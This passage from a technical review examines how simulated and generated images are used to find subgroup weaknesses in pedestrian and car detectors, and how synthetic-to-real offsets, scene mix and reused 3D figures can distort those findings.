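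The *ordinary difference* between two groups is the mean IoU of one minus the mean IoU of the other. The *matched difference* compares only pedestrians in similar situations:

1. Describe each pedestrian by five features: distance from the car, the visible share of the body, the number of visible pixels, the size of the bounding box and the position of its left edge. Rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1.
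2. For every pedestrian in the smaller group, find the most similar one in the larger group, meaning the one at the shortest straight-line distance in these five features.
3. Drop any pair that is more than 0.2 apart.
4. Subtract one IoU from the other in each remaining pair, and average the results.

If the ordinary difference is large but the matched difference is close to zero, the groups differ mainly because their members appeared in different situations. If both differences are large, the cause is probably something about the group itself.

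The researchers first checked that the five features are related to the score. When they paired pedestrians at random, the differences in IoU had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Pairing by a single feature reduced this by up to 13%, and each additional feature reduced it by less than the one before. Differences within individual pairs therefore remain very noisy, and only the averages are informative.

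They then compared the four figures with the highest mean IoU (assets 4, 8, 24 and 26) with the two lowest (assets 9 and 23).

| Strong figure | Weak figure | Ordinary difference in IoU | Matched difference in IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.156 | 0.051 |
| 24 | 9 | 0.174 | 0.023 |
| 26 | 9 | 0.183 | −0.027 |
| 4 | 23 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 23 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 23 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
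| 26 | 23 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Assets 9 and 23 have similarly low average scores, but they differ when pedestrians in similar situations are compared. Asset 4 beats asset 9 by 0.163 overall, but after this matching its lead is only 0.009, and asset 9 scores slightly higher than asset 26, the best asset. Asset 9's low average therefore reflects the situations it appeared in. Asset 23's gap to asset 26 grows from 0.203 to 0.240 after matching, so asset 23 scores badly even in situations where other pedestrians do well.

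The two figures need different remedies. More training images of asset 23 might help, since it appeared only half as often as asset 26. The researchers expect little from adding more images of asset 9, which already appeared about as often as assets 4 and 24.

Pedestrians showing asset 26 that were matched to asset 9 had a mean IoU of 0.377, while the unmatched ones had 0.616. So even on asset 26, its best pedestrian figure, the model did badly in the situations where asset 9 tended to appear. The study doesn't identify those situations, but a developer could start by comparing the matched and unmatched images.

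The method has several weaknesses, some of them serious for a safety test. Matching can only account for attributes in the table. The five features leave out pose, contrast with the background and the people standing nearby, any of which could explain the remaining gap for asset 23. Even if the figure itself is the cause, a developer can't tell from the result whether the problem is its clothes, its build or something else.

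The matching is also rather loose. The researchers left out pedestrians more than 100 metres away and boxes larger than 100,000 pixels. If the scales run up to those cutoffs, two pedestrians can differ by 20 metres in distance and still count as a pair, and boxes of 500 and 5,000 pixels are only 0.045 apart on the size scale, although the larger has ten times the area. Nearest neighbours in a big table will often be more similar than the matching threshold requires, but the study doesn't report how similar they were.

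Matching by size can hide a danger. Suppose a model detects children less reliably than adults, but the difference vanishes after matching. The tester has learned that the model does worse on children because they look small. Children on the street will still look small, and the model will still miss them. The matched difference is the better guide to what to fix, but the unmatched difference is closer to the risk that children face.

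Another doubt is that the table appears to come from the images used to train the model. It covers 7,394 images, exactly the size of the training set, and the researchers chose the six figures by their average performance on "the entire training data". Models usually do better on images they have learned from, so a model may handle a figure well in those images and still do poorly on it in a new scene.

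Finally, the researchers kept only pedestrians with an IoU above zero, which excludes everyone the model missed completely. If a model missed five of 100 adults and 40 of 100 children, and segmented the rest with an IoU of 0.6, the mean IoU would be 0.57 for adults and 0.36 for children. Excluding the complete misses would raise both means to 0.6 and hide the much higher miss rate for children. The comparison of assets 9 and 23 therefore measures only how accurately the model outlines the people it finds.

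### Misses that visibility can't explain

In *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors*, Hagn and Grau (2022) start with the pedestrians a detector misses completely. They also tested detectors trained on real photographs, which makes their study more relevant to a real car than the CARLA experiments. They argue that some pedestrians are too small, faint or hidden for any detector to find, but that if a detector misses somewho should have been easy to find, the likely reason is a gap in its training data.

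To decide who should be easy to find, they trained a small neural network as a classifier. It never sees the image. It receives ten numbers for each pedestrian: the position, height and width of the bounding box (four numbers), the distance, the visible pixels, the occlusion and three measures of contrast with the background. For the correct answers, Hagn and Grau ran a detector trained on VALERIE images over other VALERIE images and recorded whom it found. They used 17,012 pedestrian images for training and 26,745 for the later test, and left out people standing very close together, because detectors tend to merge their boxes. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.93. (F1 combines two shares, the detectable pedestrians that the classifier identifies and the correct answers among its "detectable" verdicts, and 1 is perfect.)

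They then ran two detectors of the same design on the simulated test images. One was trained on CityPersons, the set of German street photographs, and the other on EuroCity Persons, a set from several European countries. Hagn and Grau counted a miss as suspicious if the classifier had rated the pedestrian as detectable. Since the classifier also makes mistakes, they reported a pedestrian figure only if suspicious misses made up more than 10% of its appearances.

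Out of about 150 human figures in the simulator's library, this flagged 23 for the CityPersons detector and 15 for the EuroCity Persons detector. Both detectors had trouble with people who were sitting or kneeling, especially children. Both often missed a man in traditional Arabian clothing, and the CityPersons detector missed more figures from outside Europe in general. The flagged figures also included a woman waving her hand and a woman with a luggage trolley.

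The failure on the woman with the trolley was partly a labelling problem. The simulator's box included the trolley, while the CityPersons detector drew a tight box around the woman alone. The overlap fell below the required 0.5, so the test counted her as missed. Hagn and Grau found such cases by looking for predicted boxes with an overlap between 0.25 and 0.5. They interpret these partial detections as a sign that the detector recognises this kind of person but not the pose. In the trolley case, the detector recognised both, but its definition of the box differed from the simulator's.

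The result for sitting and kneeling children is more convincing than a plain comparison of children and adults would be, because the classifier accounts for height, distance and visible pixels. It should have rated a child who merely looked small as undetectable. But the classifier learned what is detectable from a detector trained on simulated images, probably including many of the same figures, while the detectors under test were trained only on photographs. They may have missed kneeling children because those photographs contained too few of them, or because the simulator draws them oddly. Hagn and Grau favour the first explanation. Confirming it would require adding photographs of kneeling children to CityPersons, retraining the detector and checking whether the misses go away.

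The study also ranks the ten factors by the strength of their rank correlation with the miss rate. A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities always rise together and −1 when one always falls as the other rises.

| Factor | Rank correlation with miss rate |
|---|---|
| Distance | 0.995 |
| Visible pixels | −0.995 |
| Occlusion | 0.993 |
| Contrast of the whole figure with its background | −0.953 |
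| Height in the image | −0.886 |
| Width in the image | −0.744 |
| Contrast measured segment by segment | −0.451 |
| Contrast at the edge of the figure | −0.343 |
| Vertical position | 0.093 |
| Horizontal position | 0.017 |

These values are less impressive than they look. Hagn and Grau sorted pedestrians into ranges, such as ranges of distance, and calculated a miss rate for each. A correlation of 0.995 means that the miss rate rises almost without exception from one range to the next, but it would be just as high whether the rate rose from 4% to 6% or from 4% to 90%. The factors also overlap, since distant people have fewer visible pixels. The near-zero value for vertical position is misleading because the miss rate peaks near the horizon, where the most distant people appear, and a rank correlation can't detect a peak in the middle. The table does show that anyone comparing subgroups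 has to account for distance and visibility before attributing misses to age or clothing.

### Generated cars and backgrounds

All of these methods depend on a library of 3D figures and on what its makers thought to include. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023), Boreiko, Hein and Metzen instead built test images of cars with image generators. A text prompt alone gave them too little control. When they prompted Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, for a blue sports car turned by 50 degrees on a grey background, the angle was unreliable and the colours of the car and the background sometimes got mixed up.

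They therefore divided the work among several networks. One cuts a car out of a photograph, another repaints it in a chosen colour while following its outlines, and a third turns it to a chosen angle. The tester can then resize or move the car, and either leave it on a plain background or have another network paint a street around it, with shadows and reflections. The process takes about 50 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor and does not require building a 3D model.

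Boreiko and colleagues generated each combination of attributes with 16 random seeds, so that a single bad image would not count as a weakness. They tested general-purpose detectors, not models used in cars. On plain backgrounds in 11 colours, they found combinations on which one detector usually failed and another rarely did. For example, FasterRCNN2 failed on every image of a small sports car turned by −50 degrees on a grey background, mostly by classifying it as an aeroplane. RetinaNet2 failed on 4% of the same images and YOLOv5x6 on none.

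In images with painted backgrounds, the FCOS detector mistook a purple coupe on a foggy street for a suitcase all 16 times. When the researchers turned the car from −80 to −70 degrees, FCOS recognised a car in all 16 images. It also labelled a purple SUV on a beach as a bus every time, but got 13 of 16 right when the researchers shrank the image by a factor of 2 instead of 4.5. In other scenes, changing the car's colour to black removed the error.

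Boreiko and colleagues argue that the images can't be the cause of the errors, because other detectors recognise the same cars. This rules out pictures with no recognisable car in them, but not a subtle flaw in the generated images that affects only some detectors. They also cite the average error rates as evidence that detectors work well on the images. The 7% average for YOLOv5x6 supports this, but the average is 30% for FCOS and 59% for the smaller YOLOv5n.

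Errors that disappear when a car turns by ten degrees also differ from findings like "children at dusk". A developer can collect more pictures of children, but the suitcase error doesn't represent any obvious group of real cars. A passing car would be at the bad angle only briefly, and a system that tracks objects over time might recover. The examples are better evidence that detectors can be brittle than that they fail on a particular kind of car.

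*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) extended the first version, which could show only one car at a time, to scenes with several cars. A tester draws a plan of the road from above, marking each car's position and angle, and the software works out the view from the driver's seat. The network that generates the background also receives the outline of the road, because the earlier version's network sometimes put cars on trees or in the sea.

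The researchers generated 1,200 scenes with two cars close together, with nine images per scene. They also introduced a new measure, the Mean Median Score. For each image, it uses the detector's highest confidence that a sufficiently well-placed box contains a car. A scene's score is 1 minus the median of these confidences over its nine images, so a median of 0.32 gives a score of 68%. The overall score is the average over all scenes, and lower is better. The full version also averages over several overlap requirements. The table compares this score with the usual average precision on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, at a required overlap of 0.5.

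| Detector | Average precision on COCO (higher is better) | Mean Median Score on generated scenes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x6 | 72.0 | 31.5 |
| RT-DETR-l | 70.6 | 17.6 |
| FasterRCNN2 | 67.4 | 11.2 |
| YOLOv8n | 52.4 | 43.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 45.2 | 49.5 |

The best detector on COCO comes only third on the generated scenes. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that developers should test the weakest subgroups as well as average performance. The general point is sound, but this comparison is weak support for it. The Mean Median Score (lower is better) depends on confidence, and some detectors give lower confidences than others. A detector that finds every car with a confidence of 0.7 scores 30%, while one that finds the same cars with a confidence of 0.95 scores 5%. YOLOv5x6 was also trained on images 1,280 pixels wide, whereas the published example scenes are between 170 and 512 pixels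 wide.

Comparisons within one detector avoid these problems. Sports cars were the hardest of five car types for four of the five detectors. For YOLOv8n, small city cars were the hardest by a narrow margin (48.7% against 48.2%). FasterRCNN2's score on sports cars was 14.6%, twice its 7.3% on coupes, but its average confidence differed only modestly, at about 85% for sports cars and 93% for coupes.

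Boreiko and colleagues also checked their results on images made from real photographs. They cut cars out of them and placed one in front of another on six backgrounds, producing 600 images with different degrees of occlusion. Scores on these images and on generated ones had a rank correlation of 0.91. This is encouraging for occlusion, but the check used collages and covered only cars seen from the side. It did not include the changes of colour and angle that produced the most striking errors. The researchers say no collection of real images has the labels needed to match those scenes.

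## How the synthetic-to-real gap distorts subgroup findings

A subgroup finding compares a model's performance across groups, for example its miss rates for children and for adults. Simulated images can shift both rates. If both shift by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, so the comparison still holds even though both rates are off. If they shift by different amounts, the gap measured in simulation will differ from the gap on real roads.

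### Unequal offsets

Let r be a subgroup's miss rate on real roads and s its miss rate in the simulator. The offset o is whatever the simulator adds or takes away, so s = r + o. Subtracting the equation for adults from the one for children gives

s(children) − s(adults) = [r(children) − r(adults)] + [o(children) − o(adults)]

The simulated difference is therefore the real difference plus the difference between the offsets. Suppose a model misses 12% of children and 8% of adults on real roads, a difference of 4 percentage points. The table shows what a tester would find with four pairs of offsets.

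| Offset for children (points) | Offset for adults (points) | Simulated miss rate, children | Simulated miss rate, adults | Simulated gap (points) | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 17% | 13% | 4 | none |
| 8 | 2 | 20% | 10% | 10 | exaggerated |
| 2 | 6 | 14% | 14% | 0 | hidden |
| 2 | 8 | 14% | 16% | −2 | reversed |

Unequal offsets can also create a measured gap between groups where no real one exists. If the model actually missed 8% of both children and adults, offsets of 6 points for children and 2 for adults would produce a 4-point gap.

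Rendering more images does not correct the reversal. With 100,000 simulated pedestrians in each group, the 95% confidence intervals around 14% and 16% would extend only about 0.2 points either way, so the reversed finding would look certain.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator fails to expose real failures, from false alarms, when it reports failures that do not occur in reality. For a single miss rate, a negative offset gives false confidence and a positive one gives false alarms. Comparisons between groups are less straightforward. In the last row of the table, both offsets are positive, so the simulator overstates both miss rates, but it still gives false confidence about how children fare relative to adults.

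Whether a shift affects both groups equally also depends on whether their miss rates are compared by difference or by ratio. Adding 10 points to both real rates raises them from 12% for children and 8% for adults to 22% and 18%. The gap stays at 4 points, but the model now misses children 1.2 times as often as adults instead of 1.5 times. If the simulator doubled both rates, the ratio would stay the same and the gap would grow to 8 points. The model misses children more often in both cases, but whether it meets a safety target could depend on whether the target is written as a ratio or a difference.

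Medical imaging provides some of the most direct evidence of unequal offsets, because hospital records give the age and sex of real patients. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested classifiers that recognise COVID-19 in chest scans, using real and generated images of the same subgroups. It measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. The MCC from generated images was off by an average of 0.081 for subgroups with few images in a small real test set, and by 0.178 for better represented subgroups.

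Offsets may be harmless for one attribute but not for another. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025), three melanoma classifiers showed similar patterns on real and generated images when the researchers split the results by sex or skin type, but the curves for age did not fully converge. A tester who checked only sex and skin type would have missed this.

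The evidence from driving is less direct. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors, all trained on real images, on neural reconstructions of real streets. Mean average precision fell by 24% for one detector and by 58% for another, so an offset depends on the model as well as on the images. Agreement between a detector's results on real and reconstructed images also declined as the researchers included more distant objects, so a group that tends to stand farther from the car would probably have a larger offset.

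### The wrong mix of scenes

Even perfectly realistic images can mislead if they show the wrong mix of situations. Suppose a model misses 5% of nearby pedestrians and 30% of distant ones, and these rates are the same for children and adults, both in the simulator and on real roads. Only the shares of nearby and distant pedestrians differ.

| | Near the car, real roads | Miss rate, real roads | Near the car, simulator | Miss rate, simulator |
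|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 80% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Adults | 50% | 17.5% | 50% | 17.5% |

For children, the calculation gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% on real roads and 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20% in the simulator. The model does 7.5 points better on children than on adults on real roads but 2.5 points worse in the simulator, even though every image is flawless.

The mix of scenes and the look of the images both contribute to a subgroup's offset:

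offset = Σ (simulated share − real share) × real miss rate + Σ simulated share × rendering offset

Each sum runs over the situations, here near and far. The rendering offset is the change in miss rate within one situation. The children's offset is (0.4 − 0.8) × 5 + (0.6 − 0.2) × 30 = 10 points, all from the mix of scenes. The adults' offset is zero.

A tester can remove this distortion by comparing the groups at the same distance, or by weighting the simulated results by the real shares. The first method shows no difference between the groups, and the second recovers the real rates of 10% and 17.5%. But weighting requires knowing how often real children appear near the car, and few real datasets have the labels to show this. "Near" is also a broad category, and if simulated children within it stand behind parked cars more often than real children do, the distortion returns.

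Small changes in the mix can matter a great deal because a person's size in the image strongly affects detection. On the real photographs in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, the detector's mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 for people in the smallest size band, 0.36 for the next band, and 0.57 for the largest.

*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared real and generated drone images for five tasks, including spotting illegal parking and people in need of water rescue. The two sets shared category names but differed greatly in the mix of objects, the number per image and their size. Small objects were too rare in the generated images, so testing a model on those images would reveal little about its performance on any subgroup that mostly looks small.

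Objects that a simulator leaves out can matter as much as people in the wrong places. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, trained lidar detectors on digital twins (simulated copies) of real road junctions in Hannover and Los Angeles. The twins had no walking pedestrians, so the researchers built some from simple shapes. On real scans from Los Angeles, two thirds of the confident pedestrian detections were low objects such as bollards, bins and shrubs, which the twin lacked, so a test in the twin could not have exposed these false alarms.

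Chen and Kuo's remedy could itself create a weak subgroup. Real pedestrians in the scans reached about 1.5 metres in height and the clutter about 0.86 metres, so they cut the confidence of pedestrian detections whose points reached less than 1.2 metres. Their final entry used a smoother rule based on similar features. Many young children are shorter than 1.2 metres, but the synthetic pedestrians were all between 1.6 and 1.9 metres tall, so no test on them could have shown whether the rule made the detector miss children. The detectors were competition entries for roadside sensors, but a car developer could make the same mistake.

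### Many images of few people

A simulator can also mislead because it draws the same few figures again and again. If a model handles one picture of a figure badly, it will tend to handle the next one badly too, so the second picture adds less information than a picture of someone new. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people from a few villages. They measure it with the *design effect*, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an average:

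design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of pictures per figure, and ρ is the within-asset correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between figures. The effective sample size is the total number of pictures divided by the design effect. It is the number of unrelated pedestrians that would give an equally precise average.

Gannamaneni and colleagues analysed 24,424 simulated pedestrians. If these are spread evenly over CARLA's 26 figures, m is about 939.

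| Assumed within-asset correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.4 | about 2,350 |
| 0.04 | 38.5 | about 630 |
| 0.10 | 94.8 | about 260 |

The researchers do not report ρ, but their results suggest a value near 0.04. The difference in IoU between randomly paired pedestrians had a standard deviation of about 0.35, which implies about 0.25 for single scores (0.35/√2). The best and worst of the 26 figures have average scores about 0.2 apart, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.05 between figures. ρ is therefore roughly 0.05²/0.25² = 0.04. This rough estimate applies to the IoU of pedestrians whom the model at least partly detected, not to miss rates.

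With ρ at 0.04, the 95% confidence interval for the mean IoU is about ±0.02 instead of ±0.003. Rendering more images would hardly narrow it, because the effective sample size approaches a limit as m grows. That limit is the number of figures divided by ρ, here 26/0.04 = 650, and the existing images already provide about 630. The 89 figures in SynPeDS would raise the limit to about 2,200. For CARLA's six child figures alone, the limit is 150.

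The limit is stricter when comparing children with adults. With a standard deviation of 0.05 between figures, the difference between the averages of six child figures and 20 adult figures has a standard error of √(0.05²/6 + 0.05²/20), or about 0.023. Even with unlimited images, a gap of less than about 0.05 in IoU could therefore be due to which figures are in the library, and six different child figures might show no gap or the opposite one.

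These calculations are optimistic because they treat CARLA's pedestrian figures as a random sample of the people on real streets, although the simulator's designers chose which figures to make. Some figures also appear more often than others, and all the pedestrians walk through one small town, which adds further correlation.

Varying the same figure helps less than adding new ones. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* reports that some methods vary poses and animations but leave a person's appearance largely unchanged. At the extreme, *UnrealEvent* uses a single figure and names the lack of variety as a likely limit on how well its detector generalises to real pedestrians. A test set with only one figure would give no information about differences between people.

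### Where the distortions come from

In their October 2026 review of synthetic data in object detection, Hofmeijer and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in object appearance, environmental conditions, sensors, backgrounds and scene composition. They warn that the validity of a simulated test depends on how representative and faithful the simulation is.

Changing one factor at a time removes differences in scene composition, but the measured effect carries over to real roads only if the simulator draws every value of the factor equally well. If a model's miss rate rises by 10 points when the tester changes noon to dusk, part of the increase may come from the way the simulator draws dusk.

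The review does not discuss skin or fabric, and there is little evidence on either. Real skin lets in some light and scatters it, and cloth has a weave, folds and a sheen, but a simple renderer reduces both to coloured surfaces. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a finding that synthetic images vary less than real ones in fine detail, probably because their textures are less varied. At a distance, clothing probably matters more than skin, since a face may cover only a few pixels. The synthetic-to-real offset would then differ between groups that dress differently, such as schoolchildren in bright jackets and adults in dark wool coats.

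**Lighting.** *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that placed 3D pedestrians in real street photographs with the correct geometry but ignored each scene's lighting. A figure lit for noon would stand out in a photograph taken at dusk, and a model might find it more easily than a real person. The researchers then trained a network to match the figures to the lighting.

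Simulated darkness can be harder or easier for a detector than real darkness, depending on how the tester models the camera sensor. The detector in *Making the Discrete Continuous* had a mean average precision of 0.30 on photographs that were truly dark. On daylight photographs that the researchers had darkened, it scored 0.26 with the camera's gain (its electronic amplification) unchanged, 0.33 with the gain adjusted, and 0.31 with the gain adjusted and realistic noise added.

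The differences grew at very low light. At the lowest light level, about three electrons per pixel, the score fell to zero with the gain fixed but was still 0.20 with the gain adjusted. A tester who left the gain fixed, although real cameras adjust it in the dark, could wrongly report that the model fails completely at night.

Such errors are unlikely to affect everyone equally. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that real sensor noise depends on lighting, motion and surface properties, while simulators often idealise their sensors. Someone in a dark coat hurrying across a road at dusk would therefore have a different offset from someone in a pale jacket standing in the sun. Tan, B N and Chakravarthi (2025) found in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?* that event-camera detectors trained only on CARLA's simulated sensor did much worse on real recordings, though this is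 evidence about training on synthetic data rather than testing on it.

The reconstructions that Lindström and colleagues used treat pedestrians as rigid objects, so they cannot properly show a walking person's moving legs. *BodyBridge* (Azer and Flohr, 2026) reports a related problem in networks that turn CARLA scenes into realistic video. Cars keep their shape fairly well, but a pedestrian's limbs may shift position, or the person may end up facing the other way, while the picture still looks convincing. The paper's method reduced these reversals among nearby pedestrians by 27%, so most remained.

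That method can also give children the wrong proportions. To guide the network, it fits one standard body to each pedestrian and adjusts its overall size but not its proportions. A six-year-old's head makes up about a sixth of the child's height, while an adult's is closer to an eighth, so an adult body scaled down to a child's height has too small a head. The network also receives a depth map with the figure's true outline, which may reduce the error. The direction of the resulting offset is hard to predict. A model trained on photographs may miss the figure because of its odd proportions, or it may detect the figure easily because it resembles an adult farther away.

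Differences in box size between synthetic and real labels can lower scores for some classes much more than others. In Chen and Kuo's digital twin of a Los Angeles junction, the median truck measured 5.2 × 2.1 × 2.1 metres, compared with 7.8 × 2.8 × 2.6 metres at the real junction. Even when perfectly centred on each other, boxes of these sizes have an IoU of only 0.40, below the 0.5 that the competition required. Rebuilding the twin's trucks at their real size raised average precision for trucks by 0.064 in validation. Correcting the sizes of other vehicles, which were already closer to the real ones, did not help.

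Labels on real images can be wrong too, so part of an apparent offset may come from the real data. At a required overlap of 0.75, the detector in *Making the Discrete Continuous* scored 0.29 on the realistically darkened photographs and 0.24 on the truly dark ones. The researchers suggest that people may have drawn less accurate boxes on the truly dark photographs, whereas the darkened ones kept their daylight boxes. Labellers may also miss people entirely, which is more serious. If a labeller and the model both overlook a child in a dark street, the model's miss isn't counted, and the "real" miss rate for children at night comes out too low.

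It is still unclear which of these causes matters most. Only 61 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed report more than one kind of measure, such as perception results together with safety outcomes, and even those may not show which simulator flaws change a test's conclusion.

### When a correct ranking is enough

A developer may reply that exact miss rates are unnecessary. If the simulator ranks the weakest subgroups first, the developer knows where to collect real images and what to fix. This is a reasonable use of simulation, and identifying the weakest subgroups requires much less accuracy than estimating their miss rates.

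The equation for the simulated difference shows how much less. If no two subgroups have offsets that differ by more than w points, the simulator correctly orders every pair whose real miss rates differ by more than w, and a tester can trust the direction of any simulated gap larger than w. If w is 6 points, a simulated gap of 10 points means a real gap of between 4 and 16 points. With a simulated gap of 2 points, either subgroup could have the higher real miss rate, as with the children and adults in the last row of the first table. The same reasoning covers scene composition if w includes its effects, but each subgroup also needs enough different figures to make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap.

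Picking the worst subgroups from a long list is riskier than making a single comparison, because the subgroups with the highest simulated miss rates also tend to have the largest offsets. Suppose real miss rates vary between subgroups with a standard deviation of 2 points, and offsets vary independently with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a normal distribution, a subgroup that looks 10 points worse than average in the simulator will on average be 10 × 2²/(2² + 4²) = 2 points worse on real roads. With the two standard deviations swapped, it will be 8 points worse. Ranking subgroups by simulated miss rate works when real miss rates vary much more than offsets do.

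The evidence is mixed. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work suggesting that simulation can reproduce many of the trends seen in real tests. Zhi and colleagues ranked models rather than subgroups, and found that the ranking held in one test but not in another. In the road debris test, all four systems scored lower on generated images than on real ones, but their order stayed the same. In the traffic object test, all four detectors scored higher on generated images, but the increases differed enough that a different detector came first and three of the six pairs swapped places.

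The traffic test has weaknesses. Zhi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for it, and the generated images came from tasks such as spotting illegal fishing, so they showed a different mix of scenes from the real images. But subgroup rankings are, if anything, more exposed to this problem than model rankings. Competing models are tested on the same images, whereas children and adults appear in different images, with different figures and in different situations.

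The chest-scan study gives the strongest support for using generated images to rank subgroups. Its generated images put seven subgroups in the same order as a large real test set on both MCC and recall, the share of COVID-19 cases found. For a small real test set, the rank correlation with the large one was only 0.61 on MCC. But the generated images' rank correlation was only 0.43 on a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, so their reliability for ranking subgroups depends on the measure used.

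Two details make the result less impressive. The study's list of datasets suggests that the generator learned from scans of many patients who are also in the large real test set. A driving simulator would not have that advantage for an unfamiliar street. Also, a separate classifier recognised the intended age group in only about 37% of the generated test images, when guessing would give 20%. The classifier may be poor at judging age from a scan, or some of the images may not match their age labels.

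A developer who relies on rankings therefore still needs an estimate of w, which the simulated scores cannot provide because they contain only the sum of r and o. A simulated miss rate of 14% may be a real rate of 12% plus an offset of 2 points, or a real rate of 6% plus an offset of 8 points, and real images are needed to distinguish the two.

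## Comparing a model's results on paired real and synthetic images

A paired test measures the offset directly by running one unchanged model on a real street image and a synthetic image of the same scene. If both images show the same people in the same places, the mix of scenes is the same, so any change in the results comes from how the synthetic image looks. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) notes that researchers had already used the original Virtual KITTI to compare object tracking on real drives and on their virtual copies.

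### What a set of pairs can show

Suppose a tester has 100 pairs of real and synthetic images, each pair showing one child at dusk. The model misses 12 of the children in the real images and 14 in the synthetic ones, so the offset is 2 percentage points. The offset would be the same whether the model missed the same 12 children in both sets plus 2 more in the synthetic images, or missed entirely different children in each set.

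| | Mostly the same children missed | Different children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in both images | 10 | 0 |
| Missed only in the real image | 2 | 12 |
| Missed only in the synthetic image | 4 | 14 |
| Found in both images | 84 | 74 |
| Agreement | 94% | 74% |

A tester who only wants a miss rate could use either column, but a developer who wants to learn about real failures by studying simulated ones needs the left column, because no simulated miss in the right column matches a real miss.

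Agreement also has to be higher than chance alone would produce. If misses in the two images were unrelated, the model would find about 76% of the children in both images and miss about 2% in both, for an agreement of 77%. This baseline is higher for models that fail less often.

For the results in the left column, the 95% confidence interval for the offset is about ±5 points. Two unpaired sets of 100 children would give about ±9. But a subgroup finding depends on the difference between two offsets, such as those for children and adults. Measuring that difference to within 3 points would take roughly 500 pairs per group, even if the results agreed as closely as in the left column.

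### Why the model has to stay the same

An offset depends on the model as well as the images, so Safaei and colleagues fix the model's weights, image preprocessing and all other settings before comparing results. Lindström and colleagues show how much changing the model can matter. They took the three detectors they had tested on reconstructed streets, trained them further on a mixture that included reconstructed images, and tested them again. The scores are mean average precision.

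| Detector | Further training with reconstructions | Real images | Reconstructed images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | no | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% |
| FCOS3D | yes | 31.2 | 23.5 | 25% |
| PETR | no | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% |
| PETR | yes | 35.1 | 29.3 | 17% |
| BEVFormer | no | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% |
| BEVFormer | yes | 38.5 | 31.7 | 18% |

The test images were the same before and after retraining, so the gap shrank because the detectors had learned to handle the flaws in the reconstructions and, in PETR's case, partly because it had become worse on real images. Retraining is a reasonable way to make simulation more useful if the retrained detector is the one used in the car. Otherwise, the simulated results describe a different detector from the one on the road. For the same reason, a paired result no longer applies once the developer updates the model.

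Lindström and colleagues also measured agreement without human labels. They treated the detections on the real image as the truth and scored the detections on the reconstruction against them, then swapped the roles and averaged the two scores. Before the further training, agreement was 46 out of 100 for FCOS3D, 55 for PETR and 77 for BEVFormer. If a detector makes the same error on both images, it counts as agreement, which is appropriate because the measure is meant to test the simulator.

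The researchers limited the 111 scenes to daytime without heavy rain, because neural reconstruction could not handle lens flare or spray. The pairs therefore leave out the situations that worry safety testers most, such as a child at dusk.

### Streets painted from label masks

Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, used an image generator to make synthetic counterparts of real images. They tested HRNetV2, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German street images. They took the label masks of 500 Cityscapes images that the network had not trained on. A label mask gives the class of each pixel, such as road or person, but no colours or textures. The generator, vid2vid, then created a new street scene from each mask.

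They chose this route because it avoids the unrealistic look of simulator images. A CARLA mask resembles a real mask much more closely than a CARLA image resembles a photograph. If the pairs show that results on generated images carry over to real ones, a tester can build a new scene in CARLA, keep only the mask, and use the same generator to produce an image from it. The remaining gap between synthetic and real results comes mostly from the generator, and comparing the pairs has already measured it.

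Rosenzweig and colleagues compared the network's IoU on each real image with its IoU on the painted counterpart. Across the images, the correlation was about 0.7 for both cars and pedestrians. For the mean IoU over all classes, it was only 0.40, and it rose to 0.46 on a larger set of 15,000 video frames. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction explains, which is about half for pedestrians and between 16% and 21% for the mean IoU.

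A constant offset between two sets of scores doesn't affect their correlation. If the IoU for pedestrians is 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55 on three real images and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 on their synthetic counterparts, the correlation is perfect, yet every synthetic score is 0.35 too low. An offset is a concern here because the network's mean IoU on the 500 painted images was only about 0.27. The correlation of 0.7 is evidence that pedestrians tend to be poorly segmented in matching images across the two sets, but not that the miss rates are the same. Testers who also have some real images can still use such a correlation to make their estimates more precise.

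A low correlation can also mislead. The network segmented the sky well in both sets, but the correlation for sky was fairly low, perhaps because the scores varied too little from image to image to correlate strongly.

### Shared size and missing coats

Both images in a pair come from the same mask, so each pedestrian has the same outline, position and neighbours in both. A pedestrian who covers 30 pixels is hard to segment in either image. Hagn and Grau's tests with simulated pedestrians found that miss rates almost always rose with distance, so shared size probably explains a good part of the 0.7.

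A *partial correlation* estimates what remains once size is taken into account:

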